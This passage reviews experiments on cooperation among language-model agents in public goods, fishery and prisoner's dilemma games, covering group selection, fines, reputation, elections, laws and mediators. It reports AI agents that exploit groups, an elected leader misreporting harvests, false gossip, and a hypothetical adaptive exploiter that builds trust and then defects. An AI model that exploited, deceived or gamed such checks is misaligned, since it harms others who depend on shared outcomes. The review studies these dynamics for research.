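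In groups of four, cooperative prompts hold 40 percent of users in the public goods game and 56 percent in the resource game. Without selection, mutation and luck would leave them at 50 percent on average. The results for small groups are therefore better evidence of weak selection against cooperative prompts than of selection in their favour.

In the resource game with groups of four, selection mainly affected which model users chose. Gemini ended up with 84 percent of users, split almost equally between the cooperative and selfish prompts. Gemini's groups of four had already done well with any mix of cooperative and selfish programs. In the public goods game, too, many of the selfishly prompted programs must have cooperated. Even if all cooperatively prompted programs had contributed in every round, the selfishly prompted ones would have had to contribute in about 42 percent of their moves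 to reach an efficiency of 65 percent.

In the public goods game, too, a model can do well among its own copies and still lose to other models. Groups made up only of Gemini's selfish programs had maintained good efficiency, but in the population with groups of 64, GPT's selfish programs ended with 65 percent of users and Gemini's with 16 percent. A likely reason is that Gemini's selfish programs contribute more often, which benefits every GPT program in the same group.

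A user who copies another's set-up receives a new program written under the same type of prompt, rather than a copy of the other user's program. An individual program that retaliates unusually well therefore can't spread by being copied. Selection favours combinations of model and prompt whose programs earn well on average.

### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If some groups contain only cooperators and earn much more than the rest, others may copy their members, even though cooperators earn less than exploiters within every mixed group. When half of all users have cooperative prompts, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of containing no selfish prompts. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in a billion billion.

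However, groups that happen to contain only cooperators do not by themselves give cooperators an advantage. If cooperators in the public goods game always contribute, a defector in a group of four earns on average half a unit more per round than a contributor, whatever the mix of agents in the population. Random grouping gives defectors and contributors the same companions on average, so the profits of all-cooperator groups are offset by those of exploiters grouped with three contributors. Cooperators gain an advantage only if they react to an exploiter in a way that lowers its group's earnings.

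Whether exploiters can take over depends heavily on how strictly conditional cooperators react to defection. In this example, permanent defectors and conditional cooperators who all use the same CC(n) rule play 20 rounds in random groups of four. As before, a CC(n) player cooperates in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least n opponents cooperated in the previous round. The results follow from the payoffs.

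| Rule of the cooperators | When they earn more than the defectors |
|---|---|
| Always contribute | never |
| CC(1) | never |
| CC(2) | when they make up between about 15 and 72 percent of the population |
| CC(3) | when they make up more than about 30 percent |

The strict CC(3) players stop contributing as soon as one defector appears. Once they are common enough to form some groups of four made up only of strict players, their earnings in those groups outweigh what they lose in the first round of other groups. They then spread and drive the defectors out.

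CC(2) players tolerate one defector. When CC(2) players are very common, most defectors are grouped with three contributors who keep contributing, and earn more than they do. As defectors become more numerous, they more often share a group with another defector, which ends the cooperation both were exploiting. The population therefore settles at about 72 percent CC(2) players and 28 percent defectors. Tolerant rules kept a group cooperating when it contained an exploiter that nothing could deter, but when successful agents are copied, those rules let exploiters multiply.

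In groups of 64, the strictest rule requires all 63 opponents to cooperate. Players who follow it earn more than permanent defectors only when they make up more than about 95 percent of the population, because otherwise they are rarely in a group where everyone follows the rule. Mistakes are frequent in groups of this size, and a rule tolerant enough to withstand them would again let exploiters profit.

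The percentages show how a group size of 64 can reverse the outcome without any change in the agents' attitudes. They don't predict the simulation's results, because these simple rules are much more uniform than the programs the models wrote. Willis and colleagues found that the number of games per generation made little difference to their results. The strength of selection did affect them, but larger groups still had a higher risk of poor outcomes.

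### Larger populations

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* varied the population size while keeping the group size at six. Its payoffs came from live models playing the ten-round collective-risk game in groups that mixed two models in every proportion. It then calculated selection from those payoffs, without having the models play again as the population changed. The calculation assumes that mutations are rare, so each new model either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. It gives a long-run weight for each of the five models.

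In a population of six agents, all of them play in the same group, and selection gave the greatest weight to Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others. At a 90 percent risk of disaster, groups in the selected populations reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when a model was picked at random. In a population of 30 with a risk of 50 or 90 percent, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gives exactly its fair share.

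The earlier case of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent gives a simplified example. The group misses its target because Qwen skips the last round. Qwen has 22 units left and each Gemini agent has 20, so with a 90 percent risk of losing everything, the expected payoff is 2.2 units for Qwen and 2.0 for each Gemini agent. All six have lost heavily, but Qwen is slightly ahead, so others are more likely to copy it.

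In a population of one Qwen agent and 29 Gemini agents, most of the Gemini agents play without Qwen and keep 20 units each. A Gemini agent shares a group with Qwen in five of 29 cases, so its expected payoff is 16.9 units, against Qwen's 2.2. Gemini is already ahead in a population of seven, one more than a group holds. Each Gemini agent is then left out of Qwen's group one time in six, which raises its expected payoff to 5.0. In the calculation from the recorded payoffs, Gemini also moved ahead at seven or eight agents.

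At a 10 percent risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations. Missing the target reduces expected payoffs only slightly at this risk. In the example with 30 agents, Qwen's expected payoff is 19.8 units and the average Gemini agent's is 19.7.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports that these winners stay the same in larger populations and under stronger selection, but change under weak selection or if one of the five models is left out. Prompts that state the player's own goal made several models contribute less, so they might also change the winners.

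A larger population helps here because it contains more groups. An exploiter that damages its own group gains nothing from doing slightly better than its victims if agents in undamaged groups do far better than both. Larger groups have the opposite effect, because the same population then forms fewer groups and random groups are more alike. The 512 users in the study by Willis and colleagues fill 128 groups of four but only eight groups of 64. If half of the users have cooperative prompts, the share in a group of four typically differs from one half by about 25 percentage points, and in a group of 64 by about six. With groups of 64, almost no group does well enough without exploiters to make exploiters in other groups look unsuccessful by comparison.

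Selecting whole groups removes the advantage that an exploiter has over its own group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* summarises a study of this, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026) by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues. In the study, prompts for language-model agents collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. A company that copies the best agent within a team is selecting individuals. If it copies the most successful team instead, an exploiter that lowers its team's total no longer benefits.

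### Selection among live agents

Experiments in which live models play in every generation are closer to how people use agents, but they make it harder to tell what drives the change. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents repeatedly decided how much to donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the top-earning half survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o.

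The new agents did not copy the survivors' strategies exactly. If a model tends to make any strategy it rewrites a little more generous, cooperation will rise over the generations even if the survivors are no better than the agents they outlasted. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore includes a control without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, whereas Vallinder and Hughes's agents could plan for the game they were playing.

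*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* simulated 50 GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks over 100 generations. The strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which the simulation copied and mutated. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every type of network, but its stability varied with the language and the network. Unlike random groups of 64, a network can let cooperators play mostly with one another, which can protect them.

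In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), live agents follow written rules that evolve. Three cooperators and three free riders play 20 rounds, and agents can pay to punish others. A language model proposes changes to each side's rules in turn, and a search procedure keeps the changes that score well. Over 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free riders' from 0.18 to 0.78.

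Each side always kept its three places, so neither could invade by spreading at the other's expense. The near-equal scores also don't show that free riding succeeded. Under the published formula, a side can score 0.78 only if it makes nearly full use of the common pool and hardly free-rides, so the former free riders may have become contributors. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these agents learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment. But some scores elsewhere in the study exceed the formula's maximum of 0.8, so the formula may not describe exactly what the experimenters measured.

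When Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded the free riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, that score stayed at about 0.20. It was already 0.18 in the first generation, so the damage came from the hostile rules the experimenters wrote at the start, not from evolution.

They also tested attackers in a grid world where agents gather resources. The cooperators' rules stayed fixed while the attackers' evolved. In the original version, attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time. In a variant, a lone attack succeeded 5 percent of the time, and an attack with an ally next to the target succeeded 60 percent. The attackers scored on average 0.27 below the cooperators in the original version and 0.66 below in the variant, so having to coordinate made attacking less effective.

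In the variant, the attackers started 0.97 behind but were only 0.40 behind by generation 30, compared with 0.36 in the original version at that point. The requirement may therefore have slowed the attackers without stopping them, but each version was run only once, so even that is uncertain.

### How closely this resembles deployment

Unlike simulated users, people who choose AI assistants rarely know what others earned, and many stay with a product because it is familiar or to avoid the effort or expense of switching. Willis and colleagues leave these factors out of their simulation, which they present as showing where imitation leads, not how quickly a real population would get there. In deployment, an assistant that performs well for its user may also be copied before anyone notices the damage to a shared service.

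Developers can also change the mix of strategies much faster than users do. When a company replaces one model with the next, every assistant running on the old model may change at once, although no user has copied another. In the simulations, a new strategy starts with one agent and must do well to spread. Affonso found that cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Across four generations of OpenAI models, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while across Google's it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent.

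The programs also keep their strategies until their users change them. A live model could respond to a growing number of exploiters by retaliating sooner, or by no longer cooperating before exploiters are common. An experimenter could test this by having live models play in the mixtures that the simulations end with and checking whether the payoffs that drove the selection still hold.

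## What limits the damage an exploiter does?

Retaliating sooner makes exploitation less profitable, but in a group it also hurts the other cooperators, who may then stop cooperating. Researchers have tried to avoid this by aiming the response at the exploiter, changing what agents expect of one another, changing who is in the group, or changing the rules of the game. Most of their experiments did not include an agent that kept defecting, so they show whether a measure helps a group cooperate but give weaker evidence on whether it limits the damage an exploiter does.

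### Fines and exclusion

The table shows how much a targeted response saves in a public goods game with four players and 20 tokens each. It lists the tokens for one round in which one player contributes nothing. In the row with fines, each contributor spends 2 tokens, and each token spent takes 3 from the exploiter. In the last row, the three contributors play without the exploiter, and their contributions still double.

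| Response | Exploiter | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 each |
| One contributor withholds its tokens | 40 | 40 for that one, 20 for the other two |
| All three withhold their tokens | 20 | 20 each |
| All three pay for a fine | 32 | 28 each |
| Exclusion | 20 | 40 each |

The fined exploiter still ends with more than the contributors, but less than the 40 tokens it would earn by contributing, so a selfish player that expects the fine would contribute. The fine costs the three contributors 6 tokens in total, while withholding costs them 30. Exclusion raises their payoff at no cost to them.

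Removing the exploiter early would prevent a similar loss on the lake. If the four fishers could remove it after its first catch of 20 tons, they could keep taking 10 tons each from a stock of 80 and land 120 tons each over the year. If it stays and they cut back to 5 tons each, they land 65 tons each.

Fines also have a weakness, because someone has to pay to impose them. A contributor that leaves the fine to the other two keeps 30 tokens, while they end with 28. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, calls such a player a second-order free rider. If others copy it until only one contributor still pays, the exploiter ends with 44 tokens and defection is profitable again. Agents in Kumar and colleagues' experiment could pay to punish, and the free riders may have learned to contribute because of this.

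### Reputation and the choice of partners

When agents play in pairs, each can refuse to deal with an exploiter without harming anyone else. But an agent that has never met the exploiter needs to hear about it from others. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a way to share this information. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner in a sentence, scores it from −1 to +1, and decides whether to keep it as a possible future partner. The agent also rates its own standing and can pass on its opinion of the partner to a third agent.

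Half of the twenty agents were exploiters, with prompts that described them as self-interested and often willing to gain at others' expense. The other ten had altruistic prompts. The table shows cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs, in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
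|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Without either measure, the altruists must have largely stopped cooperating too. Assuming that all agents moved equally often, the altruists cooperated in at most 18 percent of their moves in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the self-interested agents never cooperated. With both measures, the self-interested agents must have cooperated in at least 86 percent of their moves. The system therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing the exploiters' behaviour. This is good evidence of deterrence, but it doesn't show what would happen with an exploiter that can't be deterred.

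Isolation may also have contributed. In one run illustrated by Ren and colleagues, cooperators formed a cluster and cut their ties to defectors. If the isolated defectors then played fewer games, their defections would count for less in the average. The self-ratings are a third possibility, since an agent that has to describe how others see it may behave better whatever its partners do, but none of the four conditions tested this by removing only the self-ratings.

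### False reports and mistaken punishment

A targeted response can start a new cascade if it punishes the wrong agent. For example, an agent might falsely tell two others that a reliable cooperator cheats, leading them to defect against it as a precaution. If the cooperator plays tit-for-tat, it defects in return, and the two agents take this as confirmation of the report and pass it on. A mistaken fine can also start a cascade, because the fined contributor may fine others in revenge or stop contributing, and neighbours with strict thresholds then stop as well.

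A true report of a defection can still do harm if it leaves out the circumstances. An agent that defects against a known exploiter then has a defection on its own record. If a second agent sees only that defection, it may defect against the first, and a third may then defect against the second. This resembles the contagion that Kandori described, except that it spreads through the records to agents that never met the exploiter. The remedy is to record whom an agent was facing when it defected. Tewolde and colleagues report no consensus on whether reputation systems should include this information, but they argue that it can help expose second-order free riders.

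In Ren and colleagues' system, agents rate the credibility of gossip on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much past gossip they found unbelievable. This should weaken lies from agents with bad reputations, but it makes lies from agents with good reputations more effective. None of the four conditions included an agent instructed to lie. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, and removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points in the three games. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the system handles damaging reports, true or false.

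### Discussion and the question "what if everyone did that?"

Discussion can change what agents expect of one another without punishing anyone. Piatti and colleagues tested its effect in GovSim by removing the monthly conversation from groups of the four models that had survived most often. They estimated that discussion reduced overuse of the resource by about 21 percent. Most of the conversation was about limits on future harvests. A classifier labelled 54 percent of the statements as negotiation, 45 percent as information, and only 1 percent as a category that included both punishment and excuses.

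Neither this comparison nor the newcomer test described earlier shows how much discussion helps against an exploiter. The comparison included no exploiter, and the groups in the newcomer test could talk in every run.

Piatti and colleagues also tried universalisation, a method named after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by four months on average, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units.

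Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the test in the fishery and found the same pattern. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 12 months instead of one, and groups of Llama-3-8B agents lasted 12 instead of two. Two Llama 2 models still emptied the lake in the first month.

The added sentence also includes the amount agents can safely take, which many models have trouble working out. The improvement may therefore come more from the number than from the moral question. An experiment that gives agents only the number could test this.

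Universalisation offers little protection against an exploiter, because it assumes that everyone will follow the same rule. Suppose that every month four fishers each take a fifth of the sustainable harvest while an exploiter takes 20 tons. The stock falls from 100 tons to 80, 56 and 27, and the lake is empty in month four, one month later than if the four had kept taking 10 tons each. To save the lake, the four would have to allow for the exploiter's catch when setting their own.

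### Cooperative seeds

A group may also cooperate more if it contains a persuasive cooperator, which Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call a seed in *You Only Align Once*. They used a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members argue in turn and then vote on the team's move. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments produced by a larger model, Kimi-K2.

One seed among four ordinary copies of Qwen3-14B raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 percent. When the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38 percent, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from its arguments. Some of the effect remained after the seed was gone. In a separate test, the cooperation rate fell from 92.6 to 64.3 percent when ordinary agents replaced the seed after cooperation had become stable. The new agents could still see the outcomes of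 earlier rounds, so the group's good record may have helped sustain cooperation.

Defection spreads by the same route. Hsing and colleagues trained an uncooperative seed on arguments for defection and placed it among copies of Llama-3.1-8B, where cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent. One cooperative Qwen seed among Llama agents raised the rate from about 65 to 92 percent. The uncooperative seed had almost twice the effect in percentage points, but cooperation also had more room to fall than to rise. The uncooperative seed removed 79 percent of the existing cooperation, while the cooperative seed removed 77 percent of the existing defection. By that measure, cooperation spread about as readily as defection. No team included both kinds of seed, so we don't know which would prevail.

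A seed's influence depends on how many agents hear it. In teams of ten, one seed was enough to bring cooperation to 98 to 100 percent. In a simulation where 100 agents traded in pairs, seeds making up 20 percent of the population did not help. Late in the run, 9.7 percent of encounters between two ordinary agents ended in a completed trade, compared with 17.9 percent in a population without seeds. When seeds made up half the population, 55.3 percent did.

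In another trading test, all 100 agents had instructions to exploit others. Fine-tuned agents still completed trades in 91.5 percent of encounters, compared with 21.6 percent for unmodified agents, so the training weakened the effect of the exploitative prompt. But the fine-tuned agents traded only with each other, so the test doesn't show that cooperators can withstand an exploiter without that training.

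Seeds might even make a team easier to exploit. Hsing and colleagues selected arguments for cooperating no matter what the opponent did and filtered out arguments for retaliation. Over a full game against a team that always defects, a team that always cooperates scores −150, while a team that defects in return scores −75. As with the fine-tuning on forward-looking arguments described earlier, a higher cooperation rate does not by itself show that the agents are better off.

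### One careless fisher among better ones

Curvo and colleagues mixed different models in GovSim's fishery without giving any of them special training. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini empty the lake in the first month, so a single copy among more careful models starts out as an exploiter.

| Group | Runs that lasted the year | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12 months |
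| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 months |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | one in three | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.0 month |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.3 months |

In groups with a single GPT-4o-mini agent, that agent overharvested at first, then cut back after the others objected. In a printed conversation, it admitted to catching 20 tons and agreed to take 10 in future.

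By itself, that agreement comes too late to save the lake. If the other four agents took 10 tons each in the first month, the stock has dropped to 80 tons, which supports only 8 tons per agent. If all five then take 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60 tons and then 20, and the lake is empty in month four. This matches the GPT-4-turbo groups well. The DeepSeek groups survived, and Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents took less than their usual share when they needed to prevent a collapse. The group therefore has to make up for what the exploiter has already taken, as well as persuade it to stop.

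Which models influenced which depended on how many of each there were and how much time they had. The careful models did not copy the careless one, but with three careless agents the lake was depleted before any agent could speak. In those runs, 60 percent of harvests exceeded the sustainable share, as expected if the three GPT-4o-mini agents overharvested and the two DeepSeek agents did not.

### Leaders and laws

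In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a version of GovSim. Four candidates propose harvesting policies, the other agents vote, and the winner's policy guides the group for the next cycle. Elected leadership raised welfare by 55.4 percent and survival time by 128.6 percent. Two of the three mixes of candidates included one with a competitive personality, whose goal was to maximize its own reward and minimize everyone else's. Voters mostly chose group-minded candidates.

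Part of the improvement may come from the candidates themselves, because every group with elections included at least one prosocial candidate, while the leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents. Elections also give an exploiter who becomes leader a way to hide its own harvest, since only the leader sees the true figures and it can misreport them. Faulkner and colleagues note that rivals can expose such a leader in later cycles, when they gain access to the earlier figures. Each agent still decides how much to take, so an exploiter can ignore the policy.

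A law enforced by software removes that choice. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote laws as short programs, which took effect if a majority approved them. The laws could cap catches, impose penalties, redistribute fish or exile a member. In the lake example, an enforced cap of 10 tons would stop the exploiter without retaliation, even if a script controlled the exploiter.

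Rehm's groups contained no planted exploiter. When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of runs with laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of runs without laws. The evidence for this improvement is moderate (p = 0.035, or 0.211 after correction for six comparisons). When the lake could not feed everyone, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points.

The agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Bills that named the agent to be exiled passed 1.6 percent of the time. In a controlled test of one law, voters approved it 8.3 percent of the time when it removed a named agent immediately, but 54.7 percent of the time when it would remove an agent later under a condition that nobody yet met. This suggests that a group should agree on the penalty for overharvesting before anyone has overharvested. But an exploiter could also use this tendency by proposing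 a harmless-looking condition that would later remove a rival.

Most of these bills aimed to reduce the number of agents to support, not to punish misconduct. Agents might be much more willing to exile a real exploiter. When Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, approval of a bill to remove another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The bill met none of those conditions, so the drop suggests that whether the targeted agent had done something wrong affected the votes.

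### Mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* compares four mechanisms with six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Under repetition, agents play the same partners again, while under reputation they meet new partners each round and see those partners' records. The other two mechanisms work within a single game.

A mediator is a neutral program that moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. An exploiter that refuses to delegate then gets 1 point instead of 5, and its partner gets 1 instead of 0.

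A contract changes the payoffs by transferring points between the players. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must give it 3 points. The exploiter then ends with 2 points and the victim with 3, so a player scores more by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The contract protects the victim even if the exploiter keeps defecting, but only if the exploiter has signed it and cannot avoid the transfer.

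All six models defected throughout the ordinary one-off games, so each could act as an exploiter without being told to. Contracts and mediators were most effective at producing cooperation between capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. This seems to contradict the strong effect of reputation in Ren and colleagues' experiment, but their agents could avoid partners with bad reputations, and half the agents had altruistic prompts.

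Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics, the selection equation described earlier, to calculate what happens when higher-earning models spread. Selection increased cooperation under the mechanisms. The opposite happened in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64. The results probably differ because the mechanisms make exploitation less profitable.

An exploiter can still do damage when players can delegate their moves to a mediator. If the mediator contributes to a public good only when all four players delegate, a single exploiter that refuses leaves everyone with 20 tokens. If it also contributes when three delegate, the exploiter gets 50 tokens and the others get 30 each. The mediator does prevent a drawn-out cascade of defections, because it bases its decision only on the current round's delegations. Cooperation resumes as soon as all four delegate, whereas four strict conditional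 cooperators never recover from one mistake.

### How much to forgive

Every measure has to tolerate some mistakes, and an exploiter can take advantage of that tolerance. The table shows this trade-off for generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections at random, in a long match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The second column applies to two players who both use this rule, and the others to one such player facing a deliberate defector.

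| Chance of forgiving | Further one-sided defections after an accident | Partner's net gain from defecting once | Constant defector's points per round | Forgiving player's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no end until another accident | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 33% | 2 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Forgiving just under a third of defections is a good compromise at these payoffs, but a scripted exploiter earns more than twice as much from a player that forgives at this rate as from a strict one. A lower rate is safer if such exploiters are common or if the agents are under selection.

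The compromise works much less well in groups, because the members have to forgive at the same time. In a group of four CC(3) players, each needs to see three opponents cooperate before it will cooperate. If each player also has a 10 percent chance of cooperating when its rule calls for defection, full cooperation takes about 9,700 rounds on average to return after one accidental defection. With a one-third chance, it takes about 64 rounds. An agreed fresh start restores cooperation much faster. A lower threshold does too, but it lets a lone exploiter profit indefinitely. Discussion could help by letting agents agree on the month in which everyone will return to the old limit.

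### Exploiters that adapt

An exploiter that adapts can learn how much defection others tolerate and defect exactly that much. Suppose agents abandon any partner that cooperates in less than 80 percent of its moves. An exploiter that defects in one move out of five earns 3.4 points a round on average, while its partners earn 2.4 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. The rule still limits the damage, because partners who kept cooperating with a constant defector would earn nothing. An adaptive exploiter could also build a good reputation and defect only when a game has unusually high stakes.

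Reputation and the mechanisms in *CoopEval* have been tested against agents that could change their behaviour in response. In both cases many potential exploiters found it better to cooperate, as intended. Competitive candidates in the elections could also adapt, for example by lying about harvests, and GovSim's greedy newcomer sometimes responded to discussion. Attackers evolved against a particular defence only in Kumar and colleagues' grid world, where the defence was a requirement that they coordinate their attacks. By the last generation they had regained much of the effectiveness they had lost.

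These experiments did not test universalisation, cooperative seeds or self-written laws against an adaptive exploiter. Ren and colleagues, Faulkner and colleagues, and Tewolde and colleagues also did not train an agent specifically to defeat their measures. Such an agent might cooperate until others trust it, spread false reports about its critics and stay just within every limit. A useful test would let it learn over many games, then compare the cooperators' payoffs with and without the measure.
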